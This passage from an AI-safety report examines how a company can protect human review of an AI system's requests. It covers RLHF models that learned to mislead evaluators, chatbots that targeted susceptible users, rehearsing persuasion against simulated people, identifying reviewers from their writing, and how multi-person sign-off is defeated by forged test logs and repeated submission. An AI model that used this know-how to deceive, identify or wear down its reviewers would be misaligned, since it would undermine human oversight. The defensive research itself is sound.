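Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied something much closer to review in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The experiment is dated, since its 7-billion-parameter models were weak even when it was published, but it remains one of the few to measure how training models for approval affects human judges.

Researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human evaluators then judged work each model had produced before and after this training, without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. Training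 barely improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points.

| Setting | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work they approved, before and after | Evaluators who did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgements on this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 76% |
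| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 90% |

The last column is the most relevant to fresh reviewers. Most of the evaluators got worse, so the higher averages were not just due to a few gullible people, and the trained models had mainly learned things that work on people in general. In the two question settings, the reward came from other people's judgements, and the effect carried over to 35 people the model had never dealt with.

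No person scored the programs during training. Wen and colleagues had observed that their evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. This reward correlated with an evaluator's verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators. For that task, a fair guess about what reviewers check was enough to train against, without an elaborate simulation of a person. The trained model's faulty programs also passed tests that the evaluators wrote themselves and that were not used in training.

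The finding is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim, though they do not question the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism mainly weakens the claim that standard training has this effect. It does less to weaken the narrower point about transfer, because real evaluators still approved more wrong work from the trained models. But if a bug caused the problem in training, the size of the increase is a poor guide to what a careful developer should expect.

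Later evidence suggests that the incentive exists but does not settle the dispute. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating, a 48% increase, but misleading language also became more common. On political questions, vague hedging rose by about 10%. The comparison counted misleading phrases but did not measure whether readers made mistakes. Training on data pooled from real people also made models more persuasive in the 2025 political experiments.

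### Treating a susceptible minority differently

A system trained on feedback from many people can learn to recognise which of them will respond to a particular approach. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users. The work is now dated, and its main model had 8 billion parameters and its largest had 27 billion.

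Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on conversations with users played by another language model, which rated each conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then collected new conversations and repeated the cycle. In four settings, including personal advice and travel bookings, they designed the simulated users to reward harmful or deceptive answers. The chatbot behaved well in nearly all cases at first, but learned to give those answers within a few cycles.

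They then made only 2% of the users in one setting susceptible. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully with that 2% and properly with almost everyone else. It told them apart by cues in the background information it received about each user, even when that information did not describe the susceptible users as gullible. Each conversation lasted a single turn, so the chatbot did not learn about any user over time. It learned a general rule for identifying susceptible people, which would also apply to a reviewer it had not encountered before.

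Averages make this pattern hard to notice. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 5% of faulty requests, and a system learns to get 90% of its faulty requests past the most susceptible 2% of reviewers. The overall rate rises only to 6.7%. Williams and colleagues found the same problem with standard tests for flattery and toxic language, on which the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot replaced outright lies with subtler steering.

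Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are safer than users in one respect, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer and so can learn only what works on average. This advantage disappears if the raters chat with the model, because conversation reveals things about them.

Real users have since provided evidence that thumbs-up clicks are easy to exploit. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots already in public use, reports on models that predict whether a user will click thumbs-up or continue talking. The developers judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct training target, partly because people often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. After a failed attempt, they used the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This still optimises for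 users' approval to some extent, but less than training on it directly. The biases they describe are common across users, so the paper isn't evidence that a real chatbot singled out a few susceptible users.

### From artificial listeners to real ones

The evidence is mixed on whether lessons from simulated people apply to real ones. *UserRL* (2025) trained AI agents on simulated users in guessing games and similar tasks, then had five doctoral students take the users' place. The agents tended to do better with the students, who sometimes gave hints. That is encouraging for developers of helpful assistants, but a reviewer who suspects manipulation is unlikely to behave like a student who wants the agent to succeed. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to persuade a larger one and recorded clear gains, but did not test it on people.

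Researchers can alter an image slightly so that a neural network misidentifies it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that such alterations also shift human judgements, though much less than they shift a machine's. This fits niplav's concern that a system trained to steer another model would mostly find glitches specific to that model. Most of these glitches may not work on people, but a system that can test millions of them needs only a few to work.

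### Predicting people in general and one person in particular

How far a system can rehearse against a model of people depends on how well the model predicts them. Models already predict populations well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measured the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for a predicted distribution to match the real one. On new questions, that share was 4.7% for a specialised model small enough to run on a laptop and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 when given a few examples. On opinion surveys, the specialised model also got the direction of differences between groups right about 84% of the time.

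Individuals are harder to predict. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered standard surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. A language model then received one participant's information and predicted answers from that person that it had not seen. The 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports the following results for 150 questions on politics, religion, family and similar subjects.

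| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, race, party and other demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Both, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details predicted people's answers barely better than always guessing the most common one. The interview and surveys together closed two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers. Much less material was nearly as accurate. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a list of facts gave 68.7%, so the way people expressed themselves contributed little.

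An early version of this work became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own. This ratio makes prediction look easier than it is. Always guessing the most common answer scores 75% by the same measure, because it matches people's answers 59.3% of the time and people match their own 79.5% of the time.

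A model can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. If someone randomly answers yes to a question 80% of the time, their answers on two occasions will match 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. Better models could therefore exceed 79.5%.

The economic games are closer to review because the choices had consequences. In these games, the interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions missed people's choices by an average of 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Guessing the average choice missed by 0.28. People's self-descriptions seem to reveal much more about their opinions than about what they will do with money.

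In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had less success modelling individuals. They built "digital twins", language models given one person's answers to more than 500 questions, and compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' answers averaged only 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Models given only demographic details averaged 0.145. Average accuracy was 0.748 for the full twins, 0.734 for a generic model told nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to the humans' own.

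The gap between the two results probably depends more on the kind of question than on how new the model is. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version they tested averaged above 0.232. Park and colleagues predicted survey attitudes, and they estimated that participants had stated about one in ten of the answers outright in their interviews and that another four in ten could be inferred from what they said. Peng and colleagues used many unfamiliar tasks, from judging creative ideas to deciding what to share online. Predicting a security review would be a similarly unfamiliar task for a twin built from personality tests, but not for one built from three years of the same reviewer's decisions.

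### Centaur and the value of a person's history

Past decisions are also central to the argument over Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues trained to imitate people in psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). The full dataset contained more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. They kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested how well Centaur predicted each of their choices from the ones before it. On average, it gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised models from cognitive science. It also did better than those models on some experiments with new stories or rules.

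Critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order to give the same answer every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four, though it did worse than with the original instructions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in each person's sequence of choices, and reports that Centaur falls behind on some tasks without that history. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition.

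The last objection matters to psychologists but would not trouble a manipulator, who can use a prediction without an explanation. If much of a model's success comes from a person's earlier choices, then withholding those choices from the system does more to prevent rehearsal than keeping the system away from the person.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious problem for rehearsal, which is that Centaur often failed to behave like people when it ran on its own predictions. Predicting the next choice in a real person's record is easier than producing a whole sequence, because the model is given the person's actual choice after every step. In one task, the better-paying of two options changes halfway through. People switch after a few trials, but some runs of Centaur never did. A system rehearsing a long conversation has the same difficulty,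 since each simulated reply depends on the simulated replies before it. A single request with a single verdict avoids most of this difficulty. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's free-running behaviour resembled people's in three tasks, including one where Namazova and colleagues found that it did not, so the two groups disagree about how serious the problem is.

Findings from simulated participants can still apply to people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of human choice by running 50 experiments on Centaur in place of people. Some of what the agents learned carried over when tested against ten experiments with human participants. Those theories describe people in general, which is where simulation works best.

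### Could rehearsal replace access?

If models keep improving, limits on access might stop mattering. The argument is that a committee of reviewers is a physical system, so a good enough predictor could work out what it would decide about any proposal. An AI system could use the predicted decision as feedback and revise the proposal until it predicted approval. Fresh reviewers, budgets and delays would then achieve nothing, because the system would not need to contact a reviewer until it had found a proposal the committee would approve.

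One reply is that nobody can tell whether the predictions are accurate without asking the committee. This is a strong reason for a developer not to replace human review with a simulation, but a weaker defence against manipulation. A system that predicts wrongly risks a refusal and perhaps some suspicion, but it may tolerate a few failures.

The accuracy figures give a better idea of what rehearsal could do now. In the earlier example with ten approaches, a system that knew only the population effect succeeded 55% of the time. If person-specific effects had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a system that knew them perfectly succeeded 74% of the time. A simulation that predicted those effects with a correlation of 0.20, which the digital twins achieved for answers in general, would raise success from 55% to only 57%. A correlation of 0.64, which Park and colleagues report for survey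 questions with ordered answers, would raise success to 65%, about half the gain from perfect knowledge.

Even these figures may be too high, because neither study tested whether a model can predict which argument will move a particular person. How someone's opinion on taxes shifts after one message instead of another is probably noisier than the opinion itself. However, rehearsal makes it easy to consider more approaches. With 100 approaches instead of ten, the weak simulation would reach 67%, although nearly all of that comes from the population effect. The system would have to know the average success of all 100, and current models may be able to rank them fairly well. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues simulated, the models exaggerated the size of the effects about five times even with rich information, but the simulated and real sizes correlated at 0.92. A system choosing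 between arguments needs only the ranking, so the exaggeration wouldn't matter, though five experiments are too few to rely on.

A committee is easier to predict than its members. Suppose 60% of all reviewers would approve a request. A system that predicts approval is right 60% of the time with one random reviewer, 65% of the time with a majority vote of three, and about 83% of the time with a majority vote of 21. Individual differences cancel out as the committee grows, so modelling any one member helps the system less, and it can rely more on information about people in general. The argument that committees are predictable is therefore strongest for the population effect.

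Effects specific to one reviewer still depend on the system's access to that person and to their records. The system has at most a few demographic details about a new reviewer, and in Park and colleagues' surveys, predictions from such details were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. But the reviewer may have left years of written decisions elsewhere in the company. If the system can read them, it can practise on a model of that person before they meet. The company would need to keep its review logs, including the reasons for refusals, away from the system and out of the data used to train the system's next version.

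## Tests of whether a reviewer's identity can be hidden

Keeping review logs from an AI system does little good if the system can identify the reviewer from a reply, or link the reply to an earlier session with the same person. A company can try to hide a reviewer's name, the link between that reviewer's sessions, and identifying traits in the replies, such as writing style, expertise, opinions and timing.

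### What each kind of hiding interrupts

A system that knows a reviewer's name can look up records made elsewhere, such as published articles, forum posts or decisions in another department, and use them to rehearse its approach to that reviewer. Replacing the name with a label such as "Reviewer 7" prevents this, but the system can still spend months learning what works on Reviewer 7 through repeated contact.

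Hiding the link also means dropping the number, so that sessions cannot be linked to each other. This stops adaptive search on one person, except within a single session.

Hiding traits keeps the system from sorting reviewers into types and using what pooled search found about each type. Traits can also reveal who a reviewer is and which reviews came from the same person. A system that recognises a reviewer's favourite phrase can link the current review to that reviewer's earlier ones, whatever label the company uses.

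Hiding reviewers' identities does not stop a message that works on nearly everyone. Hiding which reviews came from the same person probably matters most, because knowing a few facts about a person added little to persuasion in experiments, while nobody has tested months of trial and error on one person.

### How little it takes to pick out one of 20

Picking out one reviewer in 20 takes 4.3 bits of information, which are easy to collect because any fact that rules out half the candidates supplies one bit. Suppose half the company's reviewers use British spelling, a quarter work evenings and a fifth specialise in security. If these traits are independent, only one person in 40 has all three. When a reply shows all three, probably no other reviewer fits.

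A bigger team helps only a little. Hiring 180 more reviewers would make the crowd ten times as large but add only 3.3 bits to the information needed to identify one of them. Even picking out one person from the whole population of the United States takes only about 28 bits. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans.

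A bare yes or no usually carries far less than one bit about who gave it. Suppose half the reviewers approve 60% of requests and the other half approve 80%. The system can guess which half a reviewer belongs to with 60% accuracy from one verdict, compared with 50% for a blind guess. It would be right about 87% of the time with 25 verdicts under one label, which is a week's work for one reviewer. Yes-or-no answers therefore reveal who gave them only slowly if the system can link them, and hardly at all if it can't.

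A written refusal reveals much more about the reviewer. Two hundred words show how they spell and punctuate, what they know, what they noticed in the request and what they think matters.

### People guess badly

Academic conferences have long hidden authors' names from the people who review their papers. This is the reverse of the company's problem, but it shows how well people can identify an anonymous writer when they have a long text and know the field. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) reports on three computing conferences, where between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess of any author. Reviewers who considered themselves experts guessed more often but were no more likely to be right. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, found that most reviewers at a theoretical computer science conference said they did not know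 the authors and could not guess them.

But several reviewers read each paper, and one correct guess is enough to break its anonymity. At two of the three conferences in the 2017 study, half of the papers or slightly more had at least one reviewer who correctly guessed an author.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) compared how well people and a language model could identify a paper's author. Twenty graduate researchers each read the titles and abstracts of five papers and chose among five possible authors from the same field. They ranked the true author first 11% of the time, worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, did so 42% of the time on the same kind of task. When the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, the model's shortlist of about two names included the true author 84% of the time, compared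 with 52% to 62% when all five worked on similar problems, even though one of those shortlists was longer. A company's security reviewers resemble the harder case, since they share a subject and probably a house style.

The good record of anonymous peer review depended partly on who was guessing identities, so a company that relies on that record would underestimate how well an AI system can identify reviewers.

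### Naming the writer of a single text

In the first large study of this ability, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues asked language models to infer personal facts about Reddit users from their posts. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the sample was 520 profiles labelled with eight attributes, including age, occupation, income and birthplace. GPT-4 inferred 84.6% of the attributes correctly, and the models did the work at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Staab and colleagues also warned that chatbots could draw out personal information through harmless-looking questions. A system under review could do this in any session that allows conversation, and three or four such facts would usually be enough to tell 20 people apart.

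Newer models can often name a text's author directly. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. Their largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The organisers never made public the reviews or who wrote them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Even with a list, identifying one person among 3,342 takes about 11.7 bits, nearly three times what it takes to identify one of the company's 20 reviewers.

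On public texts, the model's stated confidence was also a good guide to whether it was right. When that confidence was at least 25%, the model named the correct person 87% of the time. A system could therefore optimise against only the reviewers it had probably identified correctly.

A review's content seems to reveal its writer more than its layout does. Fable 5.2's explanations cited technical reasoning or references to earlier work more often when it named the right person, and focused on the general structure of a review more often when it was wrong. In one case it relied on a reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view about economic growth, and British spelling. Longer reviews are also easier to attribute. In a separate set of 398 private reviews, Fable 5.2 named the writers of 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summary reviews.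 Only two people wrote the summaries, however, so length may not explain the whole gap.

A model's ability to identify a reviewer is limited mainly by how much of that person's writing it has seen. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 76% of conference reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and of none by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. On Reddit comments of at least 200 words, it named 69% of the writers who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, and 2% of those who had not posted there at all. These results support the preference in *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* for reviewers with little or no online presence. The 55% is also probably too high for most company staff, who publish less than academics do. But a model trained on the company's own documents would become familiar with the staff's writing, and more computation can partly compensate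 when a model knows someone's writing only slightly. When Desai and colleagues let Fable 5.2 reason for as long as possible, its accuracy on accounts it knew only a little rose from 8% to about 40%, though there were only 19 such accounts.

A system that can search the web can identify a person it does not remember. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 per profile. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they may have been less careful than someone who wants to stay anonymous.

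Recognising a reviewer may also make rehearsal easier. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, given only a username and a forum. For the users it knew and could identify from real comments, it later attributed at least one of its two imitations to the right person 45% of the time. This shows that the model can reproduce something of a person's manner, but not that it can predict their decisions. Simulations built from far richer material have had mixed success at predicting decisions.

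### Linking one session to another

The model won't know most of the company's reviewers at first, so a list of their names would be of little use to it. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), open models had to pick a text's author from a list of candidates, without samples of anyone's writing. The best model was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with 15, hardly better than chance. Accuracy can be much higher with samples. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, cites a method that reached about 85% among ten authors with one example to work from. The company's system collects a sample every time a reviewer writes to it.

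Lermen and colleagues tested linking on a much larger scale. They split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, with a year's gap between them, and tried to match 5,000 earlier parts to a pool of 10,000 later ones. Their method correctly linked about a third of the users at a setting where 99% of its guesses were right. In another test, they matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, with the confidence threshold set so that 90% of guesses were right. The method found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Having 89 times as many candidates lowered the share found by only 13 percentage points, so a company would gain little anonymity by pooling its reviewers with those of a few other firms.

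These profiles summarised many posts, but a session may contain only one reply, and people are much easier to identify from several texts than from one. In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) took two sets of posts from each of 250 Reddit users. Given one user's first set, a program ranked all 250 users by how similar their second set was to it. With one post in each set, the right user was in the top eight 46% of the time, compared with 3.2% by chance. This rose to 98% with four posts in each set and 100% with eight.

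### Rewriting, fixed forms and batches

The obvious defence is to have another model rewrite each reply before it reaches the system. Ma and colleagues compared several ways to do this. An existing method, KiP, rewrites each text separately. Their own, AAST, produces several versions of each text and chooses among them so that one person's texts look less like each other and more like other people's.

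| Posts in each set | Right person in top eight, original posts | After KiP | After AAST (Phi-4 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 17.6% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 63.6% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 86.4% | 31.8% |
| 16 | 100% | 97.8% | 60.7% |

AAST brought the program almost down to chance when the program had only one post to work from, but with 16 posts it still succeeded most of the time. Rewriting therefore works much better if the company also keeps sessions short. A reviewer who sends one rewritten reply per session stays near the top row of the table, while one who chats for an hour moves towards the bottom, because the system can link every message in a session to the same person.

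The results in the table favour AAST somewhat, because AAST chose its rewrites using the same identification program that the table reports on. AAST also reduced how often an independent program, which counts short sequences of letters and words, identified the writer from one post. The rate fell from 28% to 6.4%, about twice the chance level. Neither program was a leading language model, which could also use the content of a text.

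Desai and colleagues did test rewriting against strong models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text to disguise its style while keeping its meaning, and then Argon and Opus 5.5 tried to name the author. On private peer reviews, their accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 fell from 17% to 10%, and on scientific papers only from 35% to 31%. Rewriting barely protected authors whom Opus 5.5 knew very well. Of 34 stories by such authors, it named the author of 32 before rewriting and 27.5 on average afterwards. A rewriter can change how a reviewer words an objection, but if only one person in the company would raise that objection, the rewriter would have to delete it to hide who the reviewer is.

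Reviewers are harder to identify when an AI wrote the text. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 45% of the public peer reviews that a detection program classified as human-written and 3.5% of those it classified as AI-written. People who let an AI write their reviews may be less well known, which would exaggerate the difference. If the AI also supplied the opinions, the company no longer has a human reviewer.

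None of these experiments tested fixed answer forms, but the number of possible answers limits how much a form can reveal. A form that allows approval or one of seven reasons for refusal has eight possible answers, so it carries at most three bits, fewer than the 4.3 needed to tell all 20 reviewers apart. Two forms linked to the same reviewer could carry up to six. The closest evidence on how much structured answers reveal in combination comes from Lermen and colleagues, who reduced 9,781 Reddit users to their opinions of films. With 90% of guesses correct, their method linked 3% of the users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. A choice among eight answers reveals far less than a choice among thousands of films, so forms should reveal a reviewer's identity more slowly. A system that chooses its own requests could speed this up by submitting cases on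 which it expects the reviewers to disagree.

Batching is also untested in these studies. If the company held all replies until the next morning and shuffled them, this would hide from the system how long each reviewer took and who works evenings. Batching doesn't change the wording, so it can supplement a form or a rewriter but can't replace either. If the company combined forms with batching and left out labels, its system would receive about 100 coded answers each morning, with very little to connect any two of them.

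The rewriter sees every original reply, so it must not be the system under review or share a memory with it. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* adds that developers should not train a system on feedback from sessions that use rewriting. Such training could teach the system to work around the rewriter.

Developers might also train models to refuse to identify people. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused fewer than 2% of their requests through the API. Even reliable refusals would help only when someone asks the model for a name. A system that has learned to win approval can recognise a reviewer and act on that without naming them.

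A company with 20 reviewers can check its own arrangements cheaply. It could take two sets of old replies from each reviewer, pass them through the rewriter or the form, and ask the strongest model available to pair the sets that came from the same person. Random guessing would pair 5% correctly. If the model pairs 60% correctly, the company should assume its sessions are linkable and rely on a per-reviewer budget instead.

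### What hiding costs

Rewriting loses some of what the reviewer meant. On an automatic test of whether a rewritten post preserves the original's meaning, AAST scored about 73 out of 100 for sets of 16 Reddit posts. Its rewrites kept the original's positive, negative or neutral tone in 83% to 85.5% of cases. Ma and colleagues found that another rewriting method sometimes stayed closer to the original meaning but made the writer much easier to link. A change of tone could turn "nearly there, but add a second test" into a flat refusal or into encouragement. The company can protect the verdict by sending it separately in a fixed field, but rewriting could still distort the explanation.

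A form avoids these errors by omitting the explanation. But the code for "insufficient testing" doesn't specify which test is missing, so an honest system must guess and resubmit. Allowing resubmissions takes up reviewers' time and gives a dishonest system more trials. Unlinkable sessions have a similar drawback, because a reviewer can't write "this is the same fault as last week" without revealing that last week's reviewer has returned.

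Anonymity also makes reviewers less accountable. Shah's survey of authors and reviewers, with 200 responses, found broad support for hiding authors' names but also concern that conflicts of interest become harder to detect. The same could happen in a company if nobody can see that a reviewer keeps approving requests from a friend's project. Engineers who depend on a decision would not know whom to ask about it. Reviewers might also take less care over decisions that nobody can trace to them, though none of these studies measured that.

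The company can avoid much of this by hiding its reviewers' identities only from the system. A small group of staff could keep a record of who made each decision, check it for conflicts and unusual leniency, and question the reviewer when something goes wrong. Like the review logs, that record would have to be inaccessible to the system.

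## Studies of independent sign-off by several people

Even a reviewer whose identity is perfectly hidden can approve a bad request alone. Requiring several reviewers to sign off independently prevents this, but the protection depends on how often the same request misleads all of them.

### What a second approval adds

If each of k reviewers wrongly approves a faulty request with probability p, and they err independently, then all k approve it with probability p^k. When p is 10%, that is 1% for two reviewers and 0.1% for three.

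People who read the same request rarely make their mistakes independently. The correlation ρ measures how far their mistakes coincide, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if both reviewers always fall for the same requests. For two reviewers with the same p,

P(both wrongly approve) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the probability that both reviewers approve a faulty request if their mistakes are independent, and the second is the increase caused by correlation. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.3, the result is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.7%, almost four times the 1% for independent mistakes. If the first reviewer approves a faulty request, the second will also approve it 37% of the time.

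A message that works on people in general raises ρ. Suppose that 4% of faulty requests contain a forged test log that fools 90% of reviewers, while the other 96% fool one reviewer in 15. The average reviewer still approves 10% of faulty requests, but two reviewers both approve 0.04 × 0.9² + 0.96 × (1/15)², or 3.7%, so ρ is about 0.3. Nearly nine in ten of the faulty requests that get past both contain the forgery. In the earlier model of persuasion, the excess over p² equals the variance of the population effect, m, across requests. Differences specific to one reviewer add nothing to this excess, so sign-off protects best against arguments that exploit one person's quirks.

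A third reviewer barely helps against the forgery. All three would approve 2.9% of faulty requests, compared with 0.1% if their mistakes were independent. These figures are for a system that uses the forgery only occasionally. A system that had learned how well the forgery works would use it every time, and would get past two reviewers 81% of the time and three reviewers 73% of the time. Systems trained against some people have already misled others who took no part in the training, so a company should expect reviewers' mistakes to be somewhat correlated.

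Giving the second reviewer different evidence does more than adding a third who reads the same form. If the second reviewer gets the test results directly from the test server, the forgery might fool them only 5% of the time. The two would then both approve about 0.6% of faulty requests, even if nothing else changed.

The company with 20 reviewers could estimate ρ by planting faulty requests, sending each to two people and counting how often both approve. At p = 10%, 250 planted requests should produce two or three double approvals if mistakes are independent and about nine if ρ is 0.3. The company would detect that difference about nine times in ten. At 25 planted requests a week, the test would take ten weeks.

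### Repeated submission and wrongful refusals

A low error rate for each panel gives little protection if the system can keep trying new panels. If each pair wrongly approves 3.7% of faulty requests, and the system changes its approach after every refusal, the chance that at least one of 20 pairs approves is 1 − (1 − 0.037)^20, or about 53%. If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, it would be 18%. The company's 20 reviewers can form only ten pairs with no member in common, but the system would still have a 31% chance of approval from at least one of them.

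The system is more likely to succeed if it changes its approach between submissions. In the forged-log example, sending an identical request to 20 pairs of reviewers would work only about 12% of the time, because a request that contains no forgery remains unconvincing however many people read it. A rule that blocks exact copies would therefore miss altered requests, which are more dangerous.

Refusals have to carry over from one panel to the next. The company could allow three attempts at any one goal, which would limit the chance of a wrongful approval to about 11%. It could also require the person who refused a request to confirm that the fault is gone, as well as requiring the new panel's approval. This preserves the original veto, though it gives the system another attempt at the same reviewer. Both rules need somebody to recognise when a reworded request would have the same effect as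 the refused one. The new panel should judge the request before it learns about the refusal, so that its judgement stays independent.

A company can't simply forbid resubmission, because sign-off also blocks sound requests. If three reviewers each independently refuse 10% of sound requests, all three approve only 0.9³, or about 73%, of them, and the other 27% are refused. A company with 450 sound requests a week would wrongly refuse about 120 of them.

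A less strict rule would reduce wrongful refusals but let more faulty requests through. The table below assumes that each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of faulty requests and wrongly refuses 10% of sound ones, and that wrongful refusals are independent.

| Approvals required | Faulty requests approved, if mistakes are independent | Faulty requests approved, in the forged-log example | Sound requests refused |
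|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 1% | 3.7% | 19% |
| All of three | 0.1% | 2.9% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 5.1% | 2.8% |

The company can get the results in the last row by having two reviewers judge every request and a third decide only when they disagree. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of requests, so 500 requests need about 1,090 judgements instead of 1,500. Requiring two approvals out of three may be sensible for routine purchases, but requiring all three makes more sense for actions that nobody can undo.

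### Whether the second person really checks

These calculations treat p as fixed, but people may check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too. Psychologists call this social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested it with 36 people, nearly all of them students, in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. One of each person's three tasks was to watch an automated system and verify its diagnoses by opening the raw data. Half of them believed they were checking alone, while the other half believed that a crewmate beside them was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

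People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of 144 diagnoses over 48 minutes. People with a crewmate checked 85, about 25% fewer. When a diagnosis counted as checked if either member of a pair had checked it, pairs reached 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone.

If both members of a pair had worked as hard as someone alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore removed roughly half of the expected gain. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for pairs. But people working alone checked slightly more diagnoses as the session went on, while people with a crewmate checked slightly fewer.

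The participants sat behind partitions, and the researchers had told them not to talk, so neither person's answer could have influenced the other's. Knowing that the other person was there still reduced effort, so hiding reviewers' verdicts from one another doesn't prevent that reduction.

The automated system in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured effort but not missed faults. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that included failures. People who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. In an earlier experiment with three groups, reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure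 in Automation Monitoring*, people with a crewmate again checked less than those working alone, but not if they expected the researchers to track their individual performance.

Loafing and correlation together can cancel most of the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a person working alone wrongly approves 10% of faulty requests, but this rises to 20% for each reviewer when there are two. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will approve 8.8% of faulty requests (0.2² + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8). The company would pay for twice as many judgements to reduce its error rate by 1.2 percentage points.

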